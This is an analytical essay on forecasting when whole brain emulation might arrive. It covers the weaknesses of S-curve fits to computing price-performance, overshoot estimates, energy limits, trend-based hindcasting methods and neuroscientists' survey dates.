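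Even with data from many machines, an early S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential, because small changes to the exponential's growth rate and starting level remove most of the gap between them. Suppose the measurements have independent errors of about a factor of two and are spread evenly over a period in which the matching exponential grows 22,000-fold. If the measurements stop at 10% of the ceiling, a forecaster needs roughly 8,000 of them to detect the bend at two standard errors. If they continue to the inflection point, about 180 are enough. For comparison, Nordhaus's revised history of computing lists 187 devices.

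Even then, the ceiling and the inflection point are hard to separate. Early data determine only E, which stays the same if the ceiling is ten times higher and the inflection point comes (ln 10)/k years later, or 5.6 years with the k of 0.41 used earlier. Sandberg and colleagues plot the fitting error for many combinations of L and t₀. At first, combinations across a huge area of the plot fit about equally well. As more data arrive, this area narrows to a long strip, and only later to a single best point. They also cite Daly and colleagues, who found that early data depend strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling. After the inflection point, this reverses.

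### Errors in one direction

Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasts from data this weak tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling close to twice the current level, so their errors are not evenly split between too high and too low. The two tendencies go together because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. In one of their simulated epidemics, each new forecast put the inflection point near the day of the forecast, until the actual inflection point around day 20.

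Twice the current level is a poor guess for the ceiling of an S-curve, though it is a natural one for someone who knows nothing else about the ceiling. The guess is right only if the curve is halfway up at the time of the forecast, which is unlikely because an S-curve is near its bottom or top most of the time.

People who fit such curves professionally report similar errors. Modis, who estimates in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits over 22 years, warns that with any software, the fitted curve levels off at the earliest time and lowest ceiling the procedure allows.

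Estimates of the ceiling can be biased even when the forecaster has chosen the right curve. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examines the Bass model, an S-curve that marketers use to forecast sales of new products. Across twelve innovations, the estimated final market rose by about 5% with each 10% increase in the number of adopters observed so far. The estimates drifted about as much on simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so noise and a record that stops early were enough to cause the drift. In realistic cases, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low. Adding parameters to the model made the drift larger.

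Peak oil is the best-known example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast oil production with a bell-shaped curve, which implies that cumulative production follows an S-curve. He expected production to peak around 1970 in the US and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. US production did peak in 1970 and fell for decades, but it has since passed that peak. According to Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?* (2026), US crude output reached a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, and world oil production grew by 3.5% to 100.6 million. According to Enerdata's *US crude oil production set to reach record 13.8 mb/d in 2026* (2026), the US government's energy statisticians expect another US record in 2026.

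After Hubbert, forecasters repeatedly predicted that world oil production would soon peak. Not all of them fitted S-curves, so the method isn't to blame for every failure. Still, oil was hard to forecast even though data were plentiful and the amount in the ground was finite, because the relevant ceiling is the amount worth extracting, which rises when prices increase or drilling methods improve. The ceiling in Sandberg's model is similar because it is a limit on what a dollar can buy, not on what physics allows.

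Some epidemic forecasts have failed faster. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect a total of 14.12 million people worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues note that by September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds two examples in which forecasters kept expecting a trend to flatten and it didn't: UN projections of falling birth rates and forecasts of solar power deployment. A list of famous failures doesn't show how often such forecasts fail. The same essay also includes a trend that did level off, the aircraft speed record, at about 3,500 kilometres per hour.

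A recent dispute concerns data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete half the time, where length is the time skilled people take. METR reports that this length has grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading systems and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, five months before the release of the newest system in their data. They minimised errors in task length rather than in its logarithm, so the newest systems dominated the fit and the earlier years of exponential growth had little influence on it. They offered the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, but according to Astral Codex Ten the next system released already departed from it. Growth had also been speeding up. *Efficiency vs Capability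 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's doubling times of 196 days for 2019–2025 as a whole and 131 days since 2023, whereas the doubling time of a logistic curve can only lengthen. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the METR data and don't challenge the exponential growth, but they find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the shape of the trend depends partly on the choice of unit.

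### A test with five points

Sandberg and colleagues also tested whether knowing the growth rate helps. They took a logistic curve with k = 1, L = 1 and t₀ = 0, sampled it at five times from t = −5 to t = −1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then estimated the parameters by Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior (a distribution over the possible values) and gives more weight to values that fit the measurements well. Their priors were uniform, from 0 to 4 for k, from 0 to 2 for L, and from −4 to 4 for t₀. They repeated this 500 times with new noise.

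| Growth rate | Average estimate of the ceiling (true value 1) | Standard deviation across repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Known | 1.04 | 0.19 |

They conclude that knowing the growth rate gives a better estimate. The averages support that, but both make the method look better than it is, because the prior for the ceiling ran from 0 to 2 and so was already centred on the true value of 1. A forecaster who ignored the measurements and used the middle of the prior would have estimated exactly 1 every time, which is more accurate than either average.

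The measurements contain very little information about the ceiling. The true values rise from 0.007 to 0.27, and the first three are smaller than the noise. A pure exponential with the correct growth rate has no ceiling, yet it can pass within 0.017 of all five true values, which is a third of the noise. If the prior had allowed ceilings up to 20, the measurements would hardly have reduced the probability of the high ones, and the average estimate with a known growth rate would have been several times too high.

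The estimate of 0.88 came out low even though the prior was centred on 1, which fits the general bias towards low ceilings. The standard deviations in the table measure how much the estimate varied between repetitions, not how uncertain each estimate was. According to the paper, the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

### What this means for the computing curve

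Sandberg's hardware curves are an extreme case of weak identifiability. Refitting them to resamples of the same machines gave a 90% interval for price-performance in 2100 that spans 37 orders of magnitude. Over the whole extended record, from 1892 to 2014, price-performance improved by less than 17 orders of magnitude.

The 2021 paper is about ordinary S-curves, while the 2014 results suggest an S-curve in the logarithm of price-performance. The paper's argument still applies if we measure z, the number of orders of magnitude by which price-performance exceeds the curve's floor. Since z follows an ordinary logistic curve with ceiling A, early data on z do little to constrain A. A bias towards "twice the current level" of z is a bias towards a ceiling as many orders of magnitude above the present as the floor is below it.

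Because z is measured in orders of magnitude, errors in its ceiling are far more serious than they are for an ordinary S-curve. Modis reports that he and Alain Debecker used simulations to test the accuracy of logistic fits. When the data covered about half the curve and each point had an error of about 10%, the ceiling had an error of about 20% at 95% confidence. That is often tolerable for an ordinary S-curve. But if z has a ceiling of 30 orders of magnitude, a 20% error is six orders, or a factor of a million in either direction.

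Setting the inflection point too early also distorts the forecast more, because on an S-curve in the logarithm it makes more scenarios fail and delays emulation in those that succeed.

The scatter between machines matters less. A factor of two is only 0.3 orders of magnitude, or 2% of a rise of fifteen orders. If random scatter were the only problem, the fit should be much more stable than it is. The fit is probably unstable because growth sped up and slowed down for decades at a time, which a single S-curve can't reproduce. The fitted ceiling then depends heavily on which of these periods has more machines in the sample.

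It is also unclear whether the fitted ceilings are too low. If the floor is near the level of the oldest machines, the bias would put the ceiling at about 10¹³ MIPS per dollar for data that end in 2001, as Nordhaus's do, and about 10¹⁵ for data that end in 2005. The Nordhaus median for 2100 is below 10⁹, well under the expected level, and the Koh and Magee median is nearly 10²¹, well above it, so the simple rule from the 2021 paper describes neither.

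Progress since 2014 has been slower than the fitted curves predicted. This is the opposite of what happened with oil, and the late speed-up in the Koh and Magee data is probably part of the reason. A better test, which Sandberg does not report, would cut the same record off in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, refit the curve each time, and check whether the inflection point keeps moving with the end of the data.

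### Possible remedies

Sandberg and colleagues suggest, as the simplest remedy, not forecasting with fitted S-curves. They accept that this is often impractical, because businesses and governments have to decide before the evidence is good. Their main advice is to use as much knowledge as possible about the process behind the data.

The ceiling is the most useful thing to know. A disease can't infect more people than there are, and in a simple epidemic model herd immunity comes when a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. With an R₀ of 3, that is two-thirds. But R₀ is uncertain early in an epidemic, when the forecast would be most valuable. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an earlier post that became the 2021 paper, recommends drawing a pure exponential up to the known ceiling and then estimating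 how far the real curve will lag behind it.

A forecaster must know the ceiling to apply the rule some researchers have suggested, that a forecast becomes reliable once the current level passes a third of the ceiling. The COVID-19 paper that proposed this rule badly underestimated the ceilings. Nobody has an independent estimate of the ceiling on operations per dollar in computing.

Knowing how the growth works can help even when the ceiling is unknown. Modis describes how new S-curves often begin as old ones level off, so the limit of one technology need not be the limit of the whole series. Ge and colleagues prove a related result for the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. Its growth rate then falls in steps as each component saturates, and it levels off after the last inflection point.

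If computing depends on several technologies whose effects multiply together in this way, and nobody adds new ones, its growth would slow gradually over decades. This could explain the slow levelling-off in Sandberg's curves, though it wouldn't produce exactly his formula. To use this mechanism, a forecaster would have to know how many improvements remain and when each will run out, but can't learn either from the history of computing so far.

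Symmetry would also help in estimating the ceiling. If H(y)·y is symmetrical, the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, and the second half of the curve is the first half rotated. This works only once the inflection point has passed, and only if there is some reason to expect symmetry, which nobody has given for the progress of computing. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5 but have ceilings ranging from about 0.67 to 1, because H falls at different rates after that point.

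Modis compensates for underestimated ceilings by fitting the data several times with different weights. He keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually gives recent points the most weight. His forecast for the number of US Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though within his expected error. He also warns that logistic growth requires something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, a description that fits computing price-performance poorly. Choosing the highest ceiling would also be a bad idea here because the highest of Sandberg's resampled curves exceed physical limits.

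Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, because true ceilings have often been far above twice the current level. If damping becomes strong very early in a process, they would treat the estimate as an upper bound instead. The lower-bound rule gives absurd results for Sandberg's curves. It would make the Koh and Magee median of nearly 10²¹ MIPS per dollar a minimum, even though progress is already behind the pace needed to reach it by 2100.

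A lower bound is less useful for the inflection point, since it means only that the slowdown may not have started yet. Astral Codex Ten suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend nobody understands has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The result depends on when the trend began. Counting from 1940, when fast growth in computing started, the rule as applied in 2026 gives the trend an even chance of lasting until at least 2112. Counting from the speed-up around 1980, the date is 2072. If the trend began with the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found in 2015, it is 2037.

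Forecasters must also choose among many kinds of S-curve. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, identified 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. In tests on simulated data, they found it easier to identify a plausible class than the best model. Combined forecasts from several models tended to do better than the individual models' forecasts. Combining forecasts would be a reasonable way to include uncertainty about the shape of the computing curve, which Sandberg's resampling leaves out. But if all the combined models put the ceiling too low, their average will be too low as well.

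In a later review of forecasts for new products and technologies, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, Meade and Islam conclude that forecasts with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat. But a new product has a limited number of buyers, and forecasters can soon compare their predictions with actual sales. Someone forecasting how much computing a dollar will buy in 2100 has no pool of buyers to limit the ceiling and must wait decades to check the prediction.

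## How suddenly emulations would become plentiful

Sandberg calculates each scenario's overshoot, which is the number of emulations that one million dollars of hardware can run when the first emulation becomes possible. This matters because the date of the first emulation doesn't determine how many others could follow. A single emulation on a billion-dollar computer would be a scientific event, but hardware cheap enough to run a million of them would upend the labour market.

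He chose a million dollars because an emulation starts to compete with a human worker at roughly that price. The figure is reasonable, since million-dollar hardware that runs day and night for five years costs about $23 per hour of emulated work, before electricity.

### Why the bottleneck matters so much

If T is the arrival date, M(T) is price-performance on that date and C is the requirement, then

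overshoot = 10⁶ × M(T) / C

When hardware is the bottleneck, the project can only just afford the requirement, so M(T) × B = C, where B is its budget. Substituting this gives

overshoot = 10⁶ / B

Sandberg's budgets run from a million to a billion dollars, so the overshoot must lie between 0.001 and 1. M and C cancel out because the first emulation uses up the whole budget, no matter how good computers have become or how much detail the emulation needs.

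If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, price-performance keeps improving after the hardware is ready, and the overshoot grows by the same factor. In the invented scenario from earlier, a $100 million project has its hardware in 2040 but has to wait until 2053 for the neuroscience. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, price-performance improves 400-fold during the wait. The overshoot rises from 0.01 to 4, and the project could buy hardware for 400 emulations on the first day. If price-performance had grown by only 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, the hardware would not have been ready until 2057, so emulation would arrive four years later, with an overshoot of 0.01.

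A project could also use spare computing power to run fewer emulations at higher speed. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. If memory is the main expense, speeding up an emulation therefore costs less than running extra copies.

### How large the overshoots get

In Sandberg's plot of overshoot against arrival date, the densest region, which holds half of the scenarios, lies below 1,000. The top quarter reaches several billion, however, and the top tenth reaches 10¹⁶. It is unclear which scenarios these percentiles cover. His paragraph starts with the cases limited by scanning or neuroscience, but the plot shows every successful scenario. The two readings differ by more than a factor of two:

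| Share of scenarios | Percentiles cover all successes | Percentiles cover only scanning- and neuroscience-limited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Several billion or more, among all successes | 25% | 11% |
| Several billion or more, among scanning- and neuroscience-limited cases | 57% | 25% |
| 10¹⁶ or more, among all successes | 10% | 4% |
| 10¹⁶ or more, among scanning- and neuroscience-limited cases | 23% | 10% |

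The wording slightly favours the first reading, but the hardware curves fit the second better. Running three billion level 5 emulations on a million dollars of hardware would require 3 × 10¹⁹ MIPS per dollar. In 2100, the median Koh and Magee curve is only about 25 times higher than that, and in most scenarios limited by scanning or neuroscience, emulations arrive decades earlier. Those scenarios have better computers than the median, so this comparison doesn't settle which reading is right.

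Sandberg is unsure how plausible the extreme cases are. They occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computers have become extremely cheap. Energy use is another reason to doubt them. If each operation erases one bit, 10¹⁶ emulations at level 4, the level in the earlier table that needs the least computation, would use at least 29 terawatts at the Landauer limit. A million dollars' worth of hardware would then use about eight times the world's present electricity generation, which only reversible computing could avoid.

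### How a ceiling limits overshoot

If price-performance levels off, the overshoot also levels off, however late the breakthrough comes. The next table uses the median price-performance in 2100 from each of Sandberg's datasets.

| Level of detail | Overshoot in 2100, Nordhaus | Overshoot in 2100, Koh and Magee |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 640 | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 0.06 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
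| 6. Metabolome | 0.00006 | 8 × 10⁷ |

A value below 0.001 means that one emulation would cost more than a billion dollars. At the Nordhaus median, level 5 emulations would be possible but cost about $16 million each, and waiting longer would hardly lower the cost. Sandberg reports that typical overshoots are about the same size for both datasets, but extreme ones are smaller with Nordhaus's.

The exponential fit generally gives mild overshoots, even though it has no ceiling, because emulation arrives long before growth could make them extreme. Hardware usually arrives last, which keeps the overshoot at 1 or less. Even if neuroscience took twenty years longer than hardware, growth of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year would add a factor of only about 600.

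### An estimate from present-day chips

Emulations would be less plentiful on hardware sold today. The 2026 forum memo mentioned earlier estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. A language model helped write the memo and wrote most of its appendices, which contain the detailed calculation, so the steps are worth checking.

The calculation starts from a model with five compartments per neuron, taken from the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Simulating 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, updated 10,000 times a second, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. An H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on this kind of arithmetic, so the simulation would need about 200,000 chips. But cortical neurons fire only a few times a second, so the memo assumes that an event-driven program would run the whole simulation 10 to 50 times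 faster. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips must hold the state of every synapse, active or not. At 80 gigabytes per chip, storing 1 to 3.5 petabytes would take roughly 12,000 to 44,000 chips, close to the stated range.

The arithmetic is correct, but some of the assumptions are optimistic. Every estimate below the top of the range depends on deleting the weakest 50–90% of synapses, which nobody has validated for a brain model of this kind. If the variables that control learning need full precision, the memory requirement rises to about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. The model is also far simpler than the roadmap's level 5, which needs about 700 times the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second that the estimate starts from.

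At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 20,000 chips in the memo's central estimate would cost $600 million. The overshoot would be 0.0017, near the bottom of the range for hardware-limited scenarios. But scanning and neuroscience aren't ready, so hardware has time to improve. The table extends the estimate using three growth rates, in orders of magnitude per year, measured for graphics processors and AI chips.

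| Arrival date | Growth of 0.081 | Growth of 0.12 | Growth of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2050 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 2075 | 16 | 1,300 | 360,000 |

These numbers will be too high if memory gets cheaper more slowly than processing, and too low if programmers find better ways to run the emulation. Either way, they are far from several billion. The extreme overshoots come from fitted curves that rise much faster than computing has improved since 2014.

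Extra speed would also be limited, because the chips must synchronise after every time step. The memo puts the practical maximum at about five times real time. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) assumes that cost stays roughly proportional to speed up to ten million times human speed, which would require very different hardware.

### Energy as a brake

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so an emulation running on 20,000 of them would draw 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1,400 an hour, which is affordable for the first emulation and small compared with the memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour for renting the chips. But a million such emulations would need 14 terawatts, about four times the electricity the world generates. If emulation arrived on today's chips, power supply would keep it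 rare even for buyers with unlimited money.

Sandberg says better energy efficiency also adds to overshoot when neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, although his measure of overshoot includes only the price of the hardware. The Landauer limit caps how many emulations an owner could afford to keep running. The table assumes room temperature, one erased bit per operation and the same electricity price.

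| Level of detail | Minimum power per emulation | Most emulations that $1 million of electricity can run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 0.003 watts | 390 million |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 29 watts | 39,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | 29 kilowatts | 39 |
| 7. Proteome | 290 kilowatts | 4 |

Real computers would fall well short of these numbers. So without reversible computing, an overshoot in the billions is of little use for level 5 and finer, because an owner who could buy the machines could not afford to run them.

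### Three curves that are easy to confuse

Sandberg's paper includes an S-curve of computing price-performance and a rising curve of the cumulative probability that emulation has arrived, but neither forecasts how emulations would spread. Among the successful scenarios, the probability rises from 25% in 2053 to 75% in 2080. This rise takes 27 years because the arrival date is uncertain. Within any single scenario, emulation goes from impossible to possible from one year to the next.

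The number of emulations that people can run after arrival follows a third curve:

N(t) = M(t) × S(t) / C(t)

Here S is the value of the hardware that people devote to emulation, and C can now fall as engineers improve the software. Neither of the other curves determines N. If everyone knew that emulation would arrive in 2060 with an overshoot of 0.001, the probability curve would jump from 0 to 100% in that one year, but the price of an emulation, falling by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, would take another thirty years to reach a million dollars. With an overshoot of a million, emulations could become plentiful within months of arrival, even if forecasters' estimates of the date had been uncertain by half a century.

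The hardware curve determines M but not when the first emulation arrives, how much people spend or how far C falls. In scenarios where computing power only just reaches the requirement before levelling off, emulations could remain rare and cost around a billion dollars each indefinitely, unless someone found a cheaper way to run them.

### Early and gradual, late and sudden?

The idea behind overshoot comes from earlier work on AI. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the argument that human-level AI would probably follow within two decades of cheap computers as powerful as the brain. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk on the subject, Sandberg objects that software may depend on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another, so ten thousand people working for a year probably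 can't match a thousand working for ten years.

If the software is easy to develop, the first human-level AI should appear on the largest computer its builders can afford, with little capacity left for copies. If it is hard, hardware keeps improving while researchers work on the software, so when they succeed there is a large surplus of computing power for running copies. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early transition would be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth.

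This link with the date doesn't hold in Sandberg's emulation model. Emulation tends to arrive later in its hardware-limited scenarios than in the others, and these scenarios have the smallest overshoots. The clearest example is the exponential version, which has a median of 2115 and mild overshoots. Sandberg also notes that extreme overshoot is possible relatively early if scanning or neuroscience is the last obstacle. The 2010 argument depends on hardware improving on schedule, so that any long delay must come from software. If hardware can also be slow, the order in which the requirements are met predicts suddenness better than the date does.

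In 2010 Sandberg saw emulation as a possible way to avoid a late, sharp transition to AI. With more work on scanning and neuroscience, both could be ready before the hardware was, so emulations would arrive while still expensive. But he warned that researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience, which would recreate the same surplus of hardware.

### Growth after the first emulation

Hanson describes what an economy might look like once emulations are cheap. Today factories can produce machines quickly, but training a worker takes a couple of decades. An employer could train one emulation and copy it as many times as the hardware allowed. Wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy, and the economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might double every month or week.

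Hanson deliberately starts his talk after the transition, so he doesn't predict how quickly the world would get there. Nobody would use an emulation at the memo's price of $40,000 an hour to replace a worker who costs $200 an hour. The pace would also depend on how fast factories could build computers and power plants, and Hanson accepts that growth can go no faster than people and institutions can adapt. The scenario also assumes that no cheaper AI already does the same work.

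Better software could shorten the expensive phase. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post on Overcoming Bias, cites Hanson's expectation that engineers would easily find several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains at first, but that further gains would soon get harder. Three orders of magnitude would raise an overshoot of 0.001 to 1 on the same hardware. This is probably the best objection to treating hardware-limited arrival as gradual, though by then engineers may have found many of these gains while emulating animals.

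The post goes further and imagines emulated researchers improving the emulation software. Let s be the researcher-years spent on the design so far, h the amount of hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

s′ = h × e(s)

If e is proportional to s, knowledge grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on h. Suppose a project has used 10,000 researcher-years by the time emulation arrives. Then s doubles in about seven years if there is hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers, or in two and a half days if there is hardware for a million. If e rises only as the square root of s, the number of emulated researchers grows linearly instead.

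Nobody knows the shape of e, so overshoot may be less decisive than this makes it look. The equation also treats a million researchers working for a day as equal to a few thousand working for a year, contrary to Sandberg's point about serial experiments. Running the researchers faster would partly avoid this problem, but not for experiments on living tissue. If Hanson is right that efficiency gains soon get hard to find, the rapid doubling would stop after a few orders of magnitude.

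### How much warning there would be

Sandberg expects plenty of warning if hardware is the last requirement to be met, because emulations of smaller animals would show that the method works before anyone could afford to emulate a human. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. If the computing requirement grows in proportion to volume, a project with a fixed budget could emulate a mouse 17 years before a human if computing power per dollar grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 28 years before if it grows by 0.12. If a million-dollar project emulated the mouse and a billion-dollar project then attempted the human, the gap at the faster rate would shrink to about two years.

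If scanning is the last technology to be ready, the early emulations may all be copies of a few people, since few brains would have been scanned. Hanson also expects emulations to come from few people, perhaps mostly from about 300, but his reason is that employers would choose the most productive workers.

A neuroscience breakthrough could come with the least warning. Sandberg imagines it arriving after a long period without visible progress, when society has stopped paying attention. The present looks more like this case than the hardware-limited one, since something other than a shortage of computing power has held up emulation of the worm.

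Even so, a breakthrough would probably show up in animals first. Zanichelli and colleagues want validated emulations of worms, fish and flies to guide and justify the large investments that emulating mammals would require. They also note that the field has no standard criteria for judging an emulation, so outsiders might not recognise the first real success among the many models that merely move convincingly. If neuroscience is the last obstacle, the equipment for scanning a human brain will already exist by then, and someone may have used it. Going from a convincing mouse emulation to a human one could then take little longer than the tests.

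## Other forecasting methods and the dates they give

Forecasters can also extrapolate past progress without assuming a ceiling, the step that makes fitted S-curves so unstable. This method is also easier to test, because many technologies have cost records long enough for researchers to hide the later years and try to predict them.

### Trends without a ceiling

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran such a test on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. For each technology, they used hindcasting, which means they fitted a formula to the data before a given year and compared its forecast with the costs that followed.

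The simplest of the six formulas tested was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

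A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws matched past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, which happens when a formula is flexible enough to fit random variation in past data. None of the six formulas was an S-curve, but an S-curve in the logarithm could also overfit, because it has four constants to fit, compared with two for Moore's law.

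The two best laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt) while cumulative production, x, grows as e^(gt). Eliminating t gives

cost ∝ x^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly better. The two laws also tended to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would add little.

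Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. Suppose the cost of computing has been falling by about 26% a year while cumulative production has grown by about 35% a year (both are 0.3 in natural logarithms). A millionfold fall in cost then takes 46 years under Moore's law, whatever happens to production. Under Wright's law, it takes about 24 years if annual output starts growing twice as fast, but about 380 years if output growth drops to 3% a year, roughly the growth rate of the economy.

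Chip production can't outgrow the economy forever, and once its growth slows, costs fall more slowly too. Wright's law can therefore produce a gradual slowdown without a ceiling, although a wait of 380 years is close to "never" for most purposes. Its mechanism is clearer than that of the S-curve in the logarithm.

The drawback of Wright's law is that the forecaster has to predict production. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which applies the law to space launches, assumes that the mass sent to orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year, the average for 2010–2025. At that rate, the cost per kilogram falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. The starting year matters because a statistical test suggests that progress sped up around 2010, so the paper also uses growth rates averaged over 10 and 30 years. Someone forecasting the price of computing for 2070 would similarly have to choose a growth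 rate for decades of chip production.

### How uncertain a trend forecast should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a random walk with drift. They apply it to costs, but it works equally well for computing price-performance. If y is the natural logarithm of price-performance, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, or average growth per year, and nₜ is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks is the volatility, σ.

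In an ordinary exponential fit, a good or bad year is a temporary departure from a fixed line. In a random walk, such a year permanently changes the level from which later growth starts. The forecast therefore begins at the latest observation, which avoids one problem with Sandberg's exponential fit, whose line could start well below the newest machines.

Consider a millionfold gap in price-performance. A project with $230 million would face roughly this gap today if emulation needed level 6 (metabolome), going by the earlier estimate for AI chips sold at the end of 2025. Let the drift be 0.3 a year, or 0.13 orders of magnitude, which is close to the long-run average for computing, and let the volatility be 0.2. The gap, G, is 13.8 in natural logarithms. The time until the walk first crosses it has

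mean = G/μ = 46 years

standard deviation = √(Gσ²/μ³) = 4.5 years

This puts the hardware date around 2072. The standard deviation is so small because good and bad years mostly cancel out over half a century. But the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the drift exactly. An estimate from 30 years of data has a standard error of 0.2/√30, or 0.037, and a drift that is off by this much changes the wait to 41 or 53 years. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the variance of a forecast τ years ahead, from m years of data, includes both kinds of error:

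σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. After m years, the second term is larger.

The formula still underestimates forecast errors. When Farmer and Lafond made over 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice what it implied. The model fitted the errors much better once it allowed one year's shock to partly carry over into the next. The table adds these corrections to the example one at a time.

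| What the calculation includes | Standard deviation of the wait |
|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 4.5 years |
| Also a drift estimated from 30 years of data | about 7 years |
| Also runs of good and bad years | about 10 years |
| Also a volatility of 0.25 instead of 0.2 | about 12 years |

The last row uses the typical volatility for a drift of 0.3, estimated from a straight-line fit across Farmer and Lafond's technologies. Fast-improving technologies tend to be more volatile.

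Even 12 years is probably too little for a forecast this long. Farmer and Lafond tested horizons of up to 20 years, and progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at the longer horizons. They also excluded 13 of their original 66 technologies because the data didn't show statistically significant improvement. The remaining sample is suitable for technologies already known to be improving, but it can't show how often progress fails to start.

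The choice of historical period matters more than any of these corrections. Using the rates found earlier, closing a millionfold gap would take 24 years at the 2000–2014 rate in the extended Koh and Magee data, 43 years at the rate since 1892 in the same series, or 74 years at the rate for graphics processors after 2015. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the 16 years they mainly tested. This favours long records over the latest few years, but it doesn't show whether to include the slow decades before 1940.

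The level of detail matters about as much. If the same project needed only level 5, the gap would be a thousandfold and the expected wait would be 23 years, until around 2049.

A random walk with positive drift eventually crosses every level, so this model gives zero probability that whole brain emulation never arrives. This is an assumption, as is the ceiling in Sandberg's model. The random walk has the advantage that researchers have compared its errors with what happened to other technologies, a test that Sandberg's spread of curves has not had.

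### Igarashi's projection for mammals

Computing power is only one of the requirements for simulating a brain. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, Igarashi (2025) also considers progress in classifying cell types, mapping connections and recording brain activity. He estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034, and one of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. He expects a human simulation to come later but gives no date.

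The mouse date looks reasonable for hardware. GeekWire reports that Igarashi co-authored the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku described earlier. That simulation has 9 million neurons, about an eighth of the 70 million in a whole mouse brain. Simulating the whole brain at the same level of detail by 2034 requires growth of about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which is slightly faster than the 0.08 measured for graphics processors after 2015 but slower than the 0.17 for AI chips since 2023. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation, told the Allen Institute that much larger models are achievable with enough computing power.

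The measurements are a bigger worry. Combining the central estimates from several trends tends to give too early a date, as with Sandberg's three dates. Igarashi's target is also easier to reach than emulation, because a simulation with the right kinds of cells in roughly the right arrangement could count as a success by 2034 without reproducing anything a particular mouse had learned.

### What neuroscientists expect

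Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked neuroscientists for dates in their 2024 survey. Of the 312 respondents, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They had to name the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure closely enough to behave indistinguishably from it.

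| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

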